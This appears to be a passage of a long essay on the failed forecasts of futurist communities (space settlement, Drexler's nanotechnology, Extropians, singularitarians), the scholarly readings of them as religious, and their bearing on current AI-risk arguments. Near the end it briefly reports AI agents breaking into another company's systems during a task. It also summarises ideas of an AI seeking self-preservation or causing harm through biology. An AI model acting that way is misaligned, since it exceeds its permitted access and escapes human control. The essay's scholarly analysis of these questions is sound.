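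The bias he describes can be large. Suppose 100 groups set a date and 30 survive after it passes. If scholars find 90% of the survivors but only 10% of the groups that collapsed, they will study 27 survivors and 7 failures, and conclude that 79% of groups survive.

The best-supported findings are that believers, especially leaders, often reinterpret a failed prediction, and that a wider outlook can outlast a specific prediction based on it. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many groups survive. Groups may respond by preaching more, but this is not the usual reaction, and even the original theory would not have predicted it for most of the futurists. Many had made real commitments, such as signing a cryonics contract, but they usually forecast a range of years for a loosely defined technology. Drexler's readers, for example, never gathered on a set date to wait for an assembler.

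### New dates and new goals

Melton lists three responses that the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt identified. A group may say it got the date wrong, blame someone for interfering, or claim that the prophecy came true in a less obvious way. Melton thinks the last is the most common in the long run. For example, an English visionary promised a revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967. When nothing visible happened, a follower in Michigan wrote that people had taken the words too literally, and a year later she reported ample evidence of an invisible outpouring of energy. Supporters of molecular manufacturing reacted in ways that resemble all three, though often with better reasons.

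The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology is the clearest case of a group setting a new date. It moved its three forecasts back by about five years. Zygmunt noted that a group can also replace a failed date with a vaguer one. The Foresight Institute's own history, which runs to 2017, says that competition will eventually produce the most powerful technologies but that nobody can confidently predict "how, when, and at what cost". This position is sensible, but a forecast without a date can't fail. The history presents the position as part of Drexler's case from the start, although Drexler gave dates for years and the history mentions none of them.

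Drexler also changed the goal from swarms of assemblers to a desktop factory. This was a legitimate design change rather than a way to avoid a failed test, because the factory was no easier to build. But between 2005 and 2008, the institute also published a weekly digest of ways ordinary nanotechnology could help with clean water, energy, health and longevity. Successes of that kind were much easier to find, and they were not what Drexler had forecast.

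The rules for the institute's $250,000 prize for a nanoscale robot arm and computer specify the devices' features, so nobody can quietly relax the goal. According to the history, nobody had claimed the prize.

### Blaming opponents

In 2004 Drexler warned in *Wired* against the "suppression of research" in his field. The institute's history says that worries about the dangers of advanced nanotechnology helped push his version of the technology out of the government's programme. J. Storrs Hall blamed established scientists who wanted the money. The history also assigns some responsibility to Drexler himself, saying that his picture of grey goo became "a major impediment" to scientists' taking him seriously.

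Congress did drop the feasibility study, so the complaint has some basis, but whether it excuses a missed date depends on what the forecaster assumed. Drexler has a fair excuse because his 1992 forecast was conditional on generous support. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology can't use the same defence for the dates it published in 2005, because Congress's decision was well known by then.

### Taking up another technology

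The community that had moved from space colonies to molecular machines in the 1980s later turned to AI. In 2010 the Foresight Institute held a conference on combining molecular manufacturing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work. Workshops on AI for scientific progress and on blockchains followed in 2016 and 2017. In a later post about how it chooses its subjects, the institute describes annual meetings on AGI from 2017 to 2019, which included discussion of how rival countries and companies might coordinate. In 2023 Anders Sandberg, from the old Extropians' list, chaired the institute's workshop on whether copying human brains into computers could make AI safer.

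Foresight Institute's *About* page now describes a general mission to advance science and technology "for the benefit of life", and its staff include a manager for an AI centre in Berlin. The programme has changed, but some of the same people are still involved. Christine Peterson is interim president, and James Bennett, the former L5 activist, is a director.

The institute added subjects more than it replaced them, so the evidence only partly supports the view that it swaps one hope for another whenever a date passes. *Engines of Creation* already had a chapter's worth of argument about automated design in 1986, and the first post on the institute's blog, in May 2000, was about a paper on self-modifying AI. The institute says that most of its fellowships, prizes and workshops still go to molecular nanotechnology, which it considers undervalued. Taking up AI was reasonable because AI was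 advancing quickly while assemblers were not. It would be less reasonable to transfer the old confidence to AI without a new argument.

The brain-copying workshop fits an earlier pattern of proposing one future technology as the answer to another. In 1999 Yudkowsky proposed superhuman AI as the answer to molecular weapons. By 2023 some of the same circle were considering uploading, another technology on his old list, as an answer to AI.

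### Admitting error

On 26 September 2004, the Extropian Hal Finney told the mailing list about Ed Regis's profile of Drexler (Finney, 2004, *Wired article on Drexler*). In the profile, Smalley recalled a meeting at Stanford about ten years earlier, when he had tried to discuss the tip of the assembler's arm, which would do the chemistry. He said Drexler "stonewalled", as if the tip could wait. Drexler remembered Smalley demanding an impossible degree of control over every atom. Drexler thought it didn't matter that some reactions would fail, as long as enough of them worked.

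Finney had many times seen one side ask for proof that the machine would work and the other ask for proof that it wouldn't. "When reduced to these terms, Drexler loses," he wrote, because Drexler had the burden of proof. He noted that some members countered that such a powerful technology deserved investigation if there was any chance Drexler was right. That is a fair argument for funding a study, but it is not a reason to expect assemblers by a certain year.

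Finney treated the feasibility of assemblers as an open question, but he gave up the move that Drexler and his supporters had relied on since 1981, and he did so in front of people who sympathised with them. Drexler had tried to recover by calling his central claim "the Feynman thesis" and proposing the new name "zettatechnology" for his programme. Finney called the use of Feynman "pretty doubtful" and thought the new name would never catch on.

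The Foresight Institute's actions amounted to a similar concession. By 2005 it had recognised that it lacked a clear path from existing laboratory work to advanced nanotechnology, a criticism chemists had been making for at least ten years. It spent two years on a roadmap with the research organisation Battelle and several dozen participants, and three national laboratories hosted the meetings. In its outline for the project, the institute admitted that a "daunting implementation gap" remained. In 2010 Hall, then its president, wrote that nanotechnology was "shaping up differently from the neat visions" of 1989. In these statements, neither the institute nor Hall specified which forecasts had been wrong or by how much.

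Yudkowsky went further than either when he disowned everything he had written before 2002, including his plan to rush to superhuman AI. He was admirably candid about the plan, but his disavowal is too sweeping to be useful as a verdict on his forecasts, because he discarded the good arguments with the bad, without explaining why he had expected molecular manufacturing by 2010.

### Claiming success, or staying disappointed

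The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, declaring its mission essentially complete, and Max More has defended its record since. In his comment for Roots of Progress, besides his claims about Bitcoin and AI, he says that the novelist Charles Stross took the many ideas in *Accelerando* from years of reading the Extropians' list. He adds that many members went on to practical work inspired by the philosophy but stopped using its name. More himself ran a leading cryonics organisation for a decade. Some of these claims about the movement's influence are well founded, but they don't show that its forecasts were accurate.

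Max More has become more cautious about dates. *A conversation with Max More*, by Giulio Prisco, reports that More doubts whether today's AI designs will lead to superintelligence or soon solve ageing. In 1996 More called cryonics an interim measure, but he now recommends it as a "Plan A" because medical breakthroughs may come too late for his generation. Prisco, who joined the list in the late 1990s, used to find the Extropians' timelines unrealistic. Recent progress in AI has, by contrast, made him more optimistic about all their technologies. That inference is weak for the same reason the old bundle of beliefs was, since better software is little evidence of how hard it is to revive a frozen brain.

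Others kept their hopes without claiming success. Mitchell Porter, a transhumanist since his teens in the late 1980s, looks back on his life in *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world* as he approaches 55. He still thinks people should reverse ageing and go beyond the natural human condition. He is disappointed because he wanted to contribute and found that the world wasn't interested. He blames a lack of family connections and the habits of the early internet, which encouraged him to live in shared houses and do as little paid work as possible. In these reflections, he does not consider whether the technology was harder than people on the lists had supposed.

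### How the communities compare

| Community | Main reactions | Clearest admission |
|---|---|---|
| Space settlement | Turned to other space projects; a few took up nanotechnology | Henson, 1989, on the old route to space |
| Molecular manufacturing | New dates, a new design, blame for opponents, more work on AI | Hall, 2010, in general terms |
| Extropians | Declared the mission complete; claimed influence | Finney, 2004, on the burden of proof |
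| Singularitarians | Changed the plan from speed to safety | Yudkowsky, 2008, on his own reasoning |

Individuals admitted error more readily than organisations. An institute that asks donors for a five-year commitment has more to lose by announcing a failure than a man writing to a mailing list does. Admitting error was also easier for Yudkowsky than for Drexler's supporters, because he could disown his plan while his main forecast, superhuman AI, could still come true.

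None of these retrospectives marks each dated forecast right or wrong. Maxwell Tabarrok later did this for the Extropians' 1995 forecasts. Ray Kurzweil graded his own forecasts, but far more generously than the volunteers did, so grading helps only if somebody else checks the grades.

The record also over-represents people who stayed and wrote. Cosma Shalizi is unusual among those who lost faith in Drexler's vision, because he published notes about it. Only a handful of the L5 Society's thousands of members left any trace of what they came to think. The rest may have changed their minds, lost interest or forgotten to renew their subscriptions.

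## Scholars who read these movements as religious or millenarian, 2008 to 2026

Some religious movements have kept their hopes after a predicted date passed, and since 2008 several scholars have described forecasts of superhuman machines and digital immortality as religious. Some call these forecasts millenarian, meaning that people expect an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world. Critics often treat either label as a reason to distrust a forecast. That reasoning works only if the label fits the forecasters, and the Extropians, for example, were openly hostile to religion.

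### Geraci's comparison

Much of this work builds on that of Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular science writing about robots and AI, chiefly by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) describes the parallels in more detail.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypticism | Moravec and Kurzweil |
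|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Good people suffer under the forces of evil | Minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly, forget and die |
| A heavenly new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Intelligent machines and human minds share a virtual world |
| Purified bodies | Believers receive angelic bodies and live forever | People copy their minds into machines and live forever as software |

According to Geraci, the religious and AI visions also treat their outcomes as certain, the first because God has planned it and the second because evolution leads to it. Both promise to raise the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil thought that future computers could simulate dead people so accurately that the copies would be as good as the originals. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) say that the order of events is similar too. In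 the Christian version, Jesus rules on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth's final destruction, and in the AI version, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines supersede biological life.

These likenesses are specific, and resurrection is the most striking because building better computers doesn't require reviving the dead. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. But the likeness is looser for some other authors Geraci includes. Kevin Warwick, for instance, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

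### How well it fits the four communities

Geraci drew mainly on four books, two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He expanded the argument in a book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. According to Prisco's *Book Review* (2010), Geraci attended a seminar on transhumanism and religion in Second Life in 2007 and related events in the next two years. The Extropy Institute had closed by then. Geraci's 2010 article mentions it once, as the "Extropia Institute". An endnote in the 2019 introduction describes Vinge and Drexler as side contributors.

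His main evidence therefore concerns two authors whom these communities read, and a later group of transhumanists. It reveals little about what the Extropians or Drexler's circle wrote for themselves. His other findings are mixed. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed, 30% had read at least one book of this kind, but that doesn't show they believed what they read.

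His three features can still be applied to the earlier groups:

| Community | Alienation | New world | New bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space settlement | From a crowded, finite Earth | Cities in orbit | None |
| Molecular manufacturing | From scarcity and disease | Material abundance | Bodies repaired cell by cell |
| Extropians | From ageing, death and government | Very long lives in space and free markets | Bodies improved, then perhaps replaced |
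| Singularitarians | From the limits of human intelligence | A future shaped by superhuman minds | Uploaded minds |

Space settlement fits worst, because O'Neill's colonists would have kept their ordinary bodies. The singularitarians fit best. The Extropians match all three features, but Max More did not expect a sudden, apocalyptic break between the old world and the new.

Certainty about the outcome fits all of them less well. Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity. But in 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about quickly because he thought humanity would probably destroy itself first, and More told optimists to act instead of waiting for rescue.

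Giulio Prisco, who belonged to the Extropians' list, liked Geraci's book but objected to its emphasis on a conflict between mind and body. He writes that transhumanists don't hate their bodies, which he considers good machines that people could improve. The list's many discussions of supplements and cholesterol drugs support his view, because they show that members who hoped to leave their bodies one day were also trying hard to keep them working.

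### Looser definitions

The anthropologist Susannah Crockford uses a definition that covers more of these groups. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), she applies the term "technological millenarianism" to beliefs that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. She calls this framing secular because believers expect technology to do what Christians expect of the Second Coming. Her examples include the Extropians, eugenics, cryonics and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

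This definition usefully treats the abundance and the grey goo that Drexler described as two sides of one outlook, but it can cover sound forecasts as well as unsound ones. Crockford notes that the atomic age gave technology the potential to destroy humanity, so a physicist who warned of that danger would come close to meeting her definition.

James Hughes, the sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association, considers millenarian hopes older and more widespread than Christianity. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), he cites a Buddhist text about a future kingdom without war or want, where people live for 80,000 years. In his account, Enlightenment thinkers kept these hopes but expected science to fulfil them. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) already described scientists prolonging life and making new species. Hughes calls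 the singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect" and considers the World Transhumanist Association less millennialist than the Extropians.

In an earlier essay, *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) separated hopeful forms of millennial thinking from fearful ones. He argued that thinking about threats to the whole species brings in deeper biases than thinking about handguns or nuclear power does. The biases he identified were overestimating or underestimating catastrophic risks and adopting fatalistic or otherwise inappropriate attitudes towards reducing them. He wanted people to recognise these biases so that they could assess the risks better, and did not treat the likeness to religion as a reason to dismiss the risks.

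The anthropologist Beth Singler traces both existential hope and existential fear about AI to anxiety, according to Geraci and Robinson's summary of her 2019 paper. If so, a person could move from one to the other without becoming less anxious.

Thelot's essay *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies the religious reading to people who fear AI. It describes six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to give a superintelligent machine the right goals. But Thelot takes the prophecy and the utopia from optimists, who expect AI to make everyone rich, and the threat from pessimists, who expect it to kill everyone, so neither group necessarily believes the whole story.

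### Three meanings of "religious"

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The ideas resemble religion | Specific shared features that most secular forecasts lack | Only general features, such as hope or danger |
| The ideas descend from religion | Writings or testimony showing that people took them from religious sources | A documented origin elsewhere |
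| People hold the ideas for religious reasons | Belief that follows a need for meaning or salvation, whatever the evidence | Belief that changes when an argument fails |

The table of communities already covers resemblance, but it is harder to show that one set of beliefs descends from another. Geraci says that hopes of living forever in machines "borrow from" Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where popular writers on robotics often take a different view. At some Japanese factories in the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests performed rituals to welcome the robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share in the Buddha-nature. Geraci concludes that a culture's religion affects what its people expect of machines.

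That is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't separate the effects of religion from those of industry, politics or fiction. Hughes's Buddhist text also weakens Geraci's argument, because it expresses the hope of a perfect kingdom and very long lives in a tradition outside Judaism and Christianity. People everywhere want to avoid death, so they could arrive at similar hopes independently. Geraci concedes that studying ancient Christianity would not have let anyone predict the wish to upload minds.

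The political theorist Ben Jones sets a stricter test in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* (2022). He advises scholars to claim religious influence only where secular thinkers explicitly refer to religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. Kurzweil meets this condition because he published a joke picture of himself as a street prophet of the end times, and Yudkowsky meets it in a trivial sense with his Bible parody about the singularity. Neither joke shows where its author got his forecasts, so an explicit reference, though required by Jones's test, is hardly enough to establish religious influence.

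The documented origins of these movements lie outside religion. The Extropians drew on Drexler and libertarian writers, and Yudkowsky found the singularity in Vinge's fiction. Geraci acknowledges in *Engineering Prophecies* that Moravec drew on Arthur C. Clarke and other science fiction writers. These writers may have absorbed religious ideas without knowing it, but anyone who claims they did has to explain how to tell.

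Syed Mustafa Ali, who lectures in computing at the Open University, proposes a different line of descent in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He objects that Geraci writes about what "we" inherited from religion as though Europeans and Americans stood for everyone. Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. He argues that Christian Europe defined itself against Islam during the Crusades, and that apocalyptic belief was part of this. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore divided history into three ages and identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist. Columbus later shared Joachim's views and hoped to liberate Jerusalem.

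Ali uses "White Crisis" to mean the anxiety that follows when other people contest white dominance. He suggests from this history that talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving that dominance. He thinks transhumanists are redrawing the line Europeans once drew between the human and the subhuman, and now place it between the transhuman and the merely human.

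Ali is right that a comparison restricted to Western religion may mistake a local tradition for a universal one. Geraci makes a related concession in *Religion among Robots*, writing that the study of religion "arose as a tool of empire". But Ali's account of descent is weaker than his criticism. He identifies no chain of readers from Joachim to the Extropians' list, and a belief can serve a group's interests without its members holding it for that reason. He also describes White Crisis as contributing to transhumanism rather than causing it, which is more cautious but harder to test.

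### Whether members had religious reasons

Geraci calls transhumanism a religion partly because he uses a broad definition. He follows the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as working out what it is to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. The Extropians fit this definition however strongly they object. A philosopher who compares people with animals and machines arguably fits it too, so the definition can't explain why anyone believed a forecast.

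Prisco's testimony is more useful. When he joined the Extropians' list, he thought, "this is a powerful new religion for the new millennium", but he didn't post this because he expected the others to throw him off. His account shows that one member found something religious in the movement and that the group's norms discouraged saying so. Those norms make deliberate borrowing from religion unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about motives, since people can have motives they don't admit.

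The Extropians' own statements are mixed evidence for a religious reading. More's theme of overcoming limits and Tom Morrow's plan to protect members' hopes from doubt both suggest that wishes affected beliefs. But a wish to avoid death is not distinctively religious, since people who take heart medicine have it too. The *Principles* also rejected blind faith, and members argued with one another.

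The singularitarians provide better evidence for a religious reading. Yudkowsky once treated the singularity as the meaning of life and could bear the thought of humanity dying to create something greater. That resembles devotion to a higher being more closely than anything in O'Neill or Drexler. But he later abandoned the comforting parts of this outlook because he found the argument for them unsound. Religious motives may help explain his early enthusiasm but not why he gave it up.

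Some people have made the religious motive explicit. In 2008 a group that included the sociologist William Bainbridge announced the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which proposed a new religion based on science. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, Way of the Future, to promote a "Godhead" based on AI. Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, describe the church as short-lived. To look for similar beliefs among the public, they gathered 2,051 texts from six Reddit forums and used a language model to identify and group the religious ideas in them. The texts included talk of AI as a god, a saviour and an oracle.

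Chereș and colleagues say that this religious framing arose organically in the discussions. But they found the texts by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so religious language was bound to be common in the collection. The texts show that some people now talk about AI this way, but not how many do, and they aren't evidence about the motives of engineers who joined a mailing list in the 1990s.

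### Replies to the religious reading

A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Geraci suggests that the resemblance should make people doubtful, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Thelot points to a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. With 200 failures and no successes, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next forecast comes true at about 0.5%. But any such list will contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. The figure also applies to AI only if extrapolating from engineering is as unreliable as reading scripture, since most of the forecasts on the list are religious.

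Geraci grants that progress in computing, unlike a prophetic vision, can be measured. But he objects that exponential growth can't continue for long and that forecasters ignore economics and limited resources. These are his stronger arguments, and they don't depend on the comparison with apocalyptic religion.

Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, argues that apocalyptic traditions shape responses to both climate change and AI by portraying a catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable if people act now. Thelot concludes from the resemblance between AI warnings and apocalyptic traditions that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". By the same reasoning, governments could ignore climate change, even though scientists can measure the warming whatever story people tell about it.

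Critics also object that scholars can fit almost any large hope or fear to the pattern. Jones cites a speech in which President George W. Bush said that terrorists might hide in caves. Two scholars heard a reference to the Book of Revelation, in which the powerful hide in caves from God's anger. Jones thinks Bush simply meant that the Taliban were hiding in caves. Thelot's stages are similarly flexible. The fifth stage can be a secular rescue, and Thelot gives the example of scientists finding a way to divert an asteroid at the last second. The template would therefore fit astronomers who correctly predicted an impact as well as it fits false prophets.

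Hughes found a list of differences on Wikipedia and presumed that a singularitarian had written it. According to the list, people would cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, insiders get no privileges, nobody takes revenge on unbelievers, and the belief rests on evidence. Some of these differences are real, but Hughes disputes the one about privileges because he thinks most singularitarians expect to be among the lucky people who merge with superintelligence. Singularitarians also varied in how uncertain they were about the outcome. In 1999, Yudkowsky was almost sure that the future held either devouring nanomachines or a superhuman mind.

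The claim about evidence is the most important. Drexler published calculations that chemists could dispute, Yudkowsky set out his reasoning in steps, and Hanson tried to get the list's members to bet on their forecasts. A reader can find the weak step in such an argument without knowing its author's motives. But people who publish their arguments may still be unwilling to give them up. Leland Jensen's sect also made predictions that anyone could check, and Drexler's supporters sometimes counted critics' silence as support.

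### What the reading predicts beyond overconfidence

Overconfidence already explains many forecasting errors. People trust their own judgement too much, so they give dates that are too early and ranges that are too narrow, as the professional forecasters Kahn and Wiener did. The religious reading adds something only if it predicts errors that overconfidence would not produce.

One possible test is to compare errors by subject, and the results don't suggest that a wish for salvation distorted the forecasts. If it had, those about immortality and paradise should have been the worst, and those about duller technology should have been better. But forecasts of cheap rocket launches, which have nothing to do with salvation, failed badly, while those about AI, the centre of the singularitarians' hopes, were among the most successful. The results more closely fit a divide between software and physical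 engineering.

Predicted dates offer another test. People who hope to be saved need the event to happen before they die, so older forecasters should expect shorter waits. Overconfident people have no such reason to expect a shorter wait as they age. Keith Henson moved to nanotechnology once the old route to space seemed likely to take longer than his lifetime, which fits the prediction. But he is only one case, and a researcher would have to compare many forecasters' dates with their ages.

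We should also expect apocalyptic thinkers to ignore outcomes between ruin and paradise. An overconfident forecaster may be too sure of any outcome, including a dull one, while a millenarian expects one of the two extremes. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate is a clear example. Hughes's warning about fatalism applies to it, since believing that doom was otherwise almost certain made a reckless plan look sensible. Hanson and More, on the same mailing list, expected slower change with many possible results. Scholars who use the religious reading can therefore distinguish between members of the community in a way that a general charge of overconfidence doesn't allow.

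Singler's account also suggests that a disappointed believer will turn to fear more readily than to indifference. Yudkowsky's change from hope to fear fits this prediction, but his reasoning would have led him there anyway, because he still believed that AI would rapidly improve itself in a runaway process. Separating the two explanations would require seeing how people reacted if that premise failed. If researchers showed that AI could not improve itself quickly, someone who feared a runaway only because of the argument should lose that fear, while someone moved mainly by anxiety would probably find another reason to expect the end.

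## Are these communities a fair comparison for today's AI risk camps?

The comparison with religion does not show how much the earlier groups' record counts against today's AI forecasts. People on the Effective Altruism Forum have compared the earlier forecasts with today's more directly. One commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had predicted disaster from nanotechnology in much the same language he now uses for AI. The commenter thought a similar letdown was less likely with AI, but "still very plausible".

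The argument has five steps:

1. Several influential people in today's debate belonged to the earlier groups or learned from them.
2. They reason in a similar way, from a theory about a machine nobody has built to a transformation of the whole world.
3. They are similarly confident.
4. The earlier forecasts mostly failed.
5. Other people should therefore give today's forecasts less weight than the arguments alone would suggest.

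Yudkowsky fits the first three premises well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio don't fit the first, because they made their names in mainstream AI research. The third premise doesn't describe a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The comparison therefore applies best to Yudkowsky, and its most careful advocate applied it to him.

### Ben Garfinkel's examples and the replies

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He gave six examples, called them "cherry-picked", and said a fuller review would give a better impression. (Simson Garfinkel, who debated Drexler in 1990, is a different person.)

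| Example | Ben Garfinkel's label | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and extinction by default | Fairly clear-cut | He was about 20 and has disowned the view |
| His institute expected to build superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010 | Fairly clear-cut | It called the date a guess |
| In 2008 he expected a small team with little computing power to transform the economy abruptly | Disputable | Some researchers still expect a sudden jump |
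| By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, using arguments with important gaps | Disputable | The arguments were good enough to establish the basic risk |
| He relied on "coherence arguments", which use the mathematics of rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave | Disputable | Some researchers still find them sound |
| He has not publicly taken these mistakes into account | A point about his conduct | He has disowned the early views and still holds the later ones |

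One commenter objected to the selection and claimed he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in the movement. He had a point, because a forecaster who is right 70% of the time still gets six out of every twenty predictions wrong, and a critic could list only those six. Ben Garfinkel answered that selecting failures is fair when somebody is already highly respected and often points to his own successes. That justifies publishing the list, but nobody can estimate Yudkowsky's success rate from it.

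The same commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to an embarrassing school essay. Ben Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had reached this unusual view after long reflection and had founded an organisation to act on it. The forecast also closely resembled Yudkowsky's present view, since both gave an extremely high chance of near-term doom from a new technology. Garfinkel is right that the example is relevant, though a mistake made at 20 should count for less than one made at 40.

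Yudkowsky has since written that it is unreasonable to hold a teenager in 1999 to later standards, because almost nobody then attached probabilities to such forecasts. But at the time he gave a 95% chance that molecular manufacturing would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and it didn't.

His stated uncertainty is a better defence of the AI date, but it doesn't defend what he wrote about nanotechnology, where he referred to the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse".

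Another AI safety researcher replied that Yudkowsky was overconfident but that Ben Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and cautious people have better records only because they make few large claims. He proposed correcting for the overconfidence but still giving Yudkowsky's outlook substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims and the researcher gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight gives an estimate of about 20% (0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%). The researcher thought a twofold difference like this would rarely change a funding decision.

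A second researcher disagreed, because some decisions depend heavily on the exact figure. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could cause extinction matters in only one future in 10,000. If the risk is below 50%, preventing one matters in more than half. The first researcher's advice works for deciding which arguments to study, but someone dividing money between AI and pandemics needs a reliable number. Yudkowsky's record is a reason not to use his.

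Despite this record, Ben Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called "extremely high", and noted that many other experts were worried. He didn't intend his examples as an argument against everyone concerned about AI.

### Three differences from the earlier cases

The most obvious difference is that AI systems exist and researchers can measure them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks a system can complete at a set success rate, with length measured in hours of skilled human work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that used this measure. In April 2026 the best system could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters, people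 with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected 3.5. Anyone can check these forecasts within months. Drexler's supporters had no comparable measure in 1990 because there was no partly working assembler to test.

Expected dates for AI have also moved closer, whereas the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had to move its dates back. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest in a series of surveys that began in 2016. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers in 2016 put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the December 2024 survey, the date was 2042, so the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18 in only eight years.

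These are still forecasts, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. When respondents were asked when all occupations could be automated, the date with a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later than under the other wording. It isn't clear why the two answers are so far apart.

A second difference is that many worried researchers come from outside the old circle. Portfolio reports that the median respondent in the 2024 survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that a quarter gave at least 25%. AI Impacts had invited people who published at six leading venues in 2023, and few of them can have been on the Extropians' list. Only about 10% replied, so worried researchers may be over-represented, but researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish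 less at such venues.

If these researchers picked up their fears from Yudkowsky's circle, their agreement adds little independent evidence. Field's survey suggests that many did not. He asked experts about "instrumental convergence", the circle's name for the idea that an AI with almost any goal will try to preserve itself and gain resources. About 63% knew the term only by name or not at all, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. So at least 14% accepted the conclusion while knowing the term by name at most, though they could have met the idea in fiction or the news.

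The circle remains prominent in public warnings. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* included explanations of how AI could kill everyone from Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, and Thomas Larsen, who used to work there. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano also has ties to the circle, having long debated these questions with Yudkowsky.

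The third difference is money. Nobody made a large, well-funded attempt to build an assembler, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are spending heavily to build more capable AI. This spending makes success more likely, but the history of space settlement is a reason not to rely on money too much. The Space Shuttle had a government budget and a large staff, and its launches still cost far more than O'Neill expected.

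### Why capable machines are only part of the argument

All three differences make it easier to believe that very capable AI will arrive soon, but they give less support to the claim that it will cause a catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, the AI would also have to act against people's wishes, people would have to fail to stop it, and it would need some means of killing or permanently disempowering them.

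There is some evidence on the first of these further steps. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems while trying to solve a problem. Grey goo never produced even a small real incident. But we can't infer from this break-in whether people could permanently lose control of a more capable system.

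The last step often involves biology. Soares suggested that an AI could make its own organisms in an automated laboratory, and Larsen thought it could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that such work depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and would most likely fail.

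This part of the argument resembles the old forecasts more closely than the part about machine intelligence does. The futurists' forecasts were much better on software than on anything that required rebuilding matter, and Xing's objection is similar to the chemists' complaint that Drexler had left out the difficult reactions. The parallel is incomplete because viruses already exist and copy themselves, whereas nobody had ever seen an assembler. A designer would have to make something more harmful than nature has made, which is hard, but wouldn't have to show that something that copies itself is possible.

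Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. Forecasts of extinction by a given date can be tested, but only very slowly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. If he said exactly 10%, a critic said 1%, and humanity survived the decade, the result would favour the critic's forecast by only 1.1 to 1, because the critic had given survival a 99% chance and Hubinger 90%. Intermediate forecasts, such as what AI agents will do in tests, would provide more evidence.

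### How the choice of forecasts decides the answer

To see how much the old record should matter, suppose a reader is initially 50% confident that the community's judgement about future technology is reliable. A reliable community might still have a 40% chance of being as wrong about molecular manufacturing as this one was, and an unreliable one a 90% chance. Learning of the failure would then lower the reader's confidence to 31% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9)).

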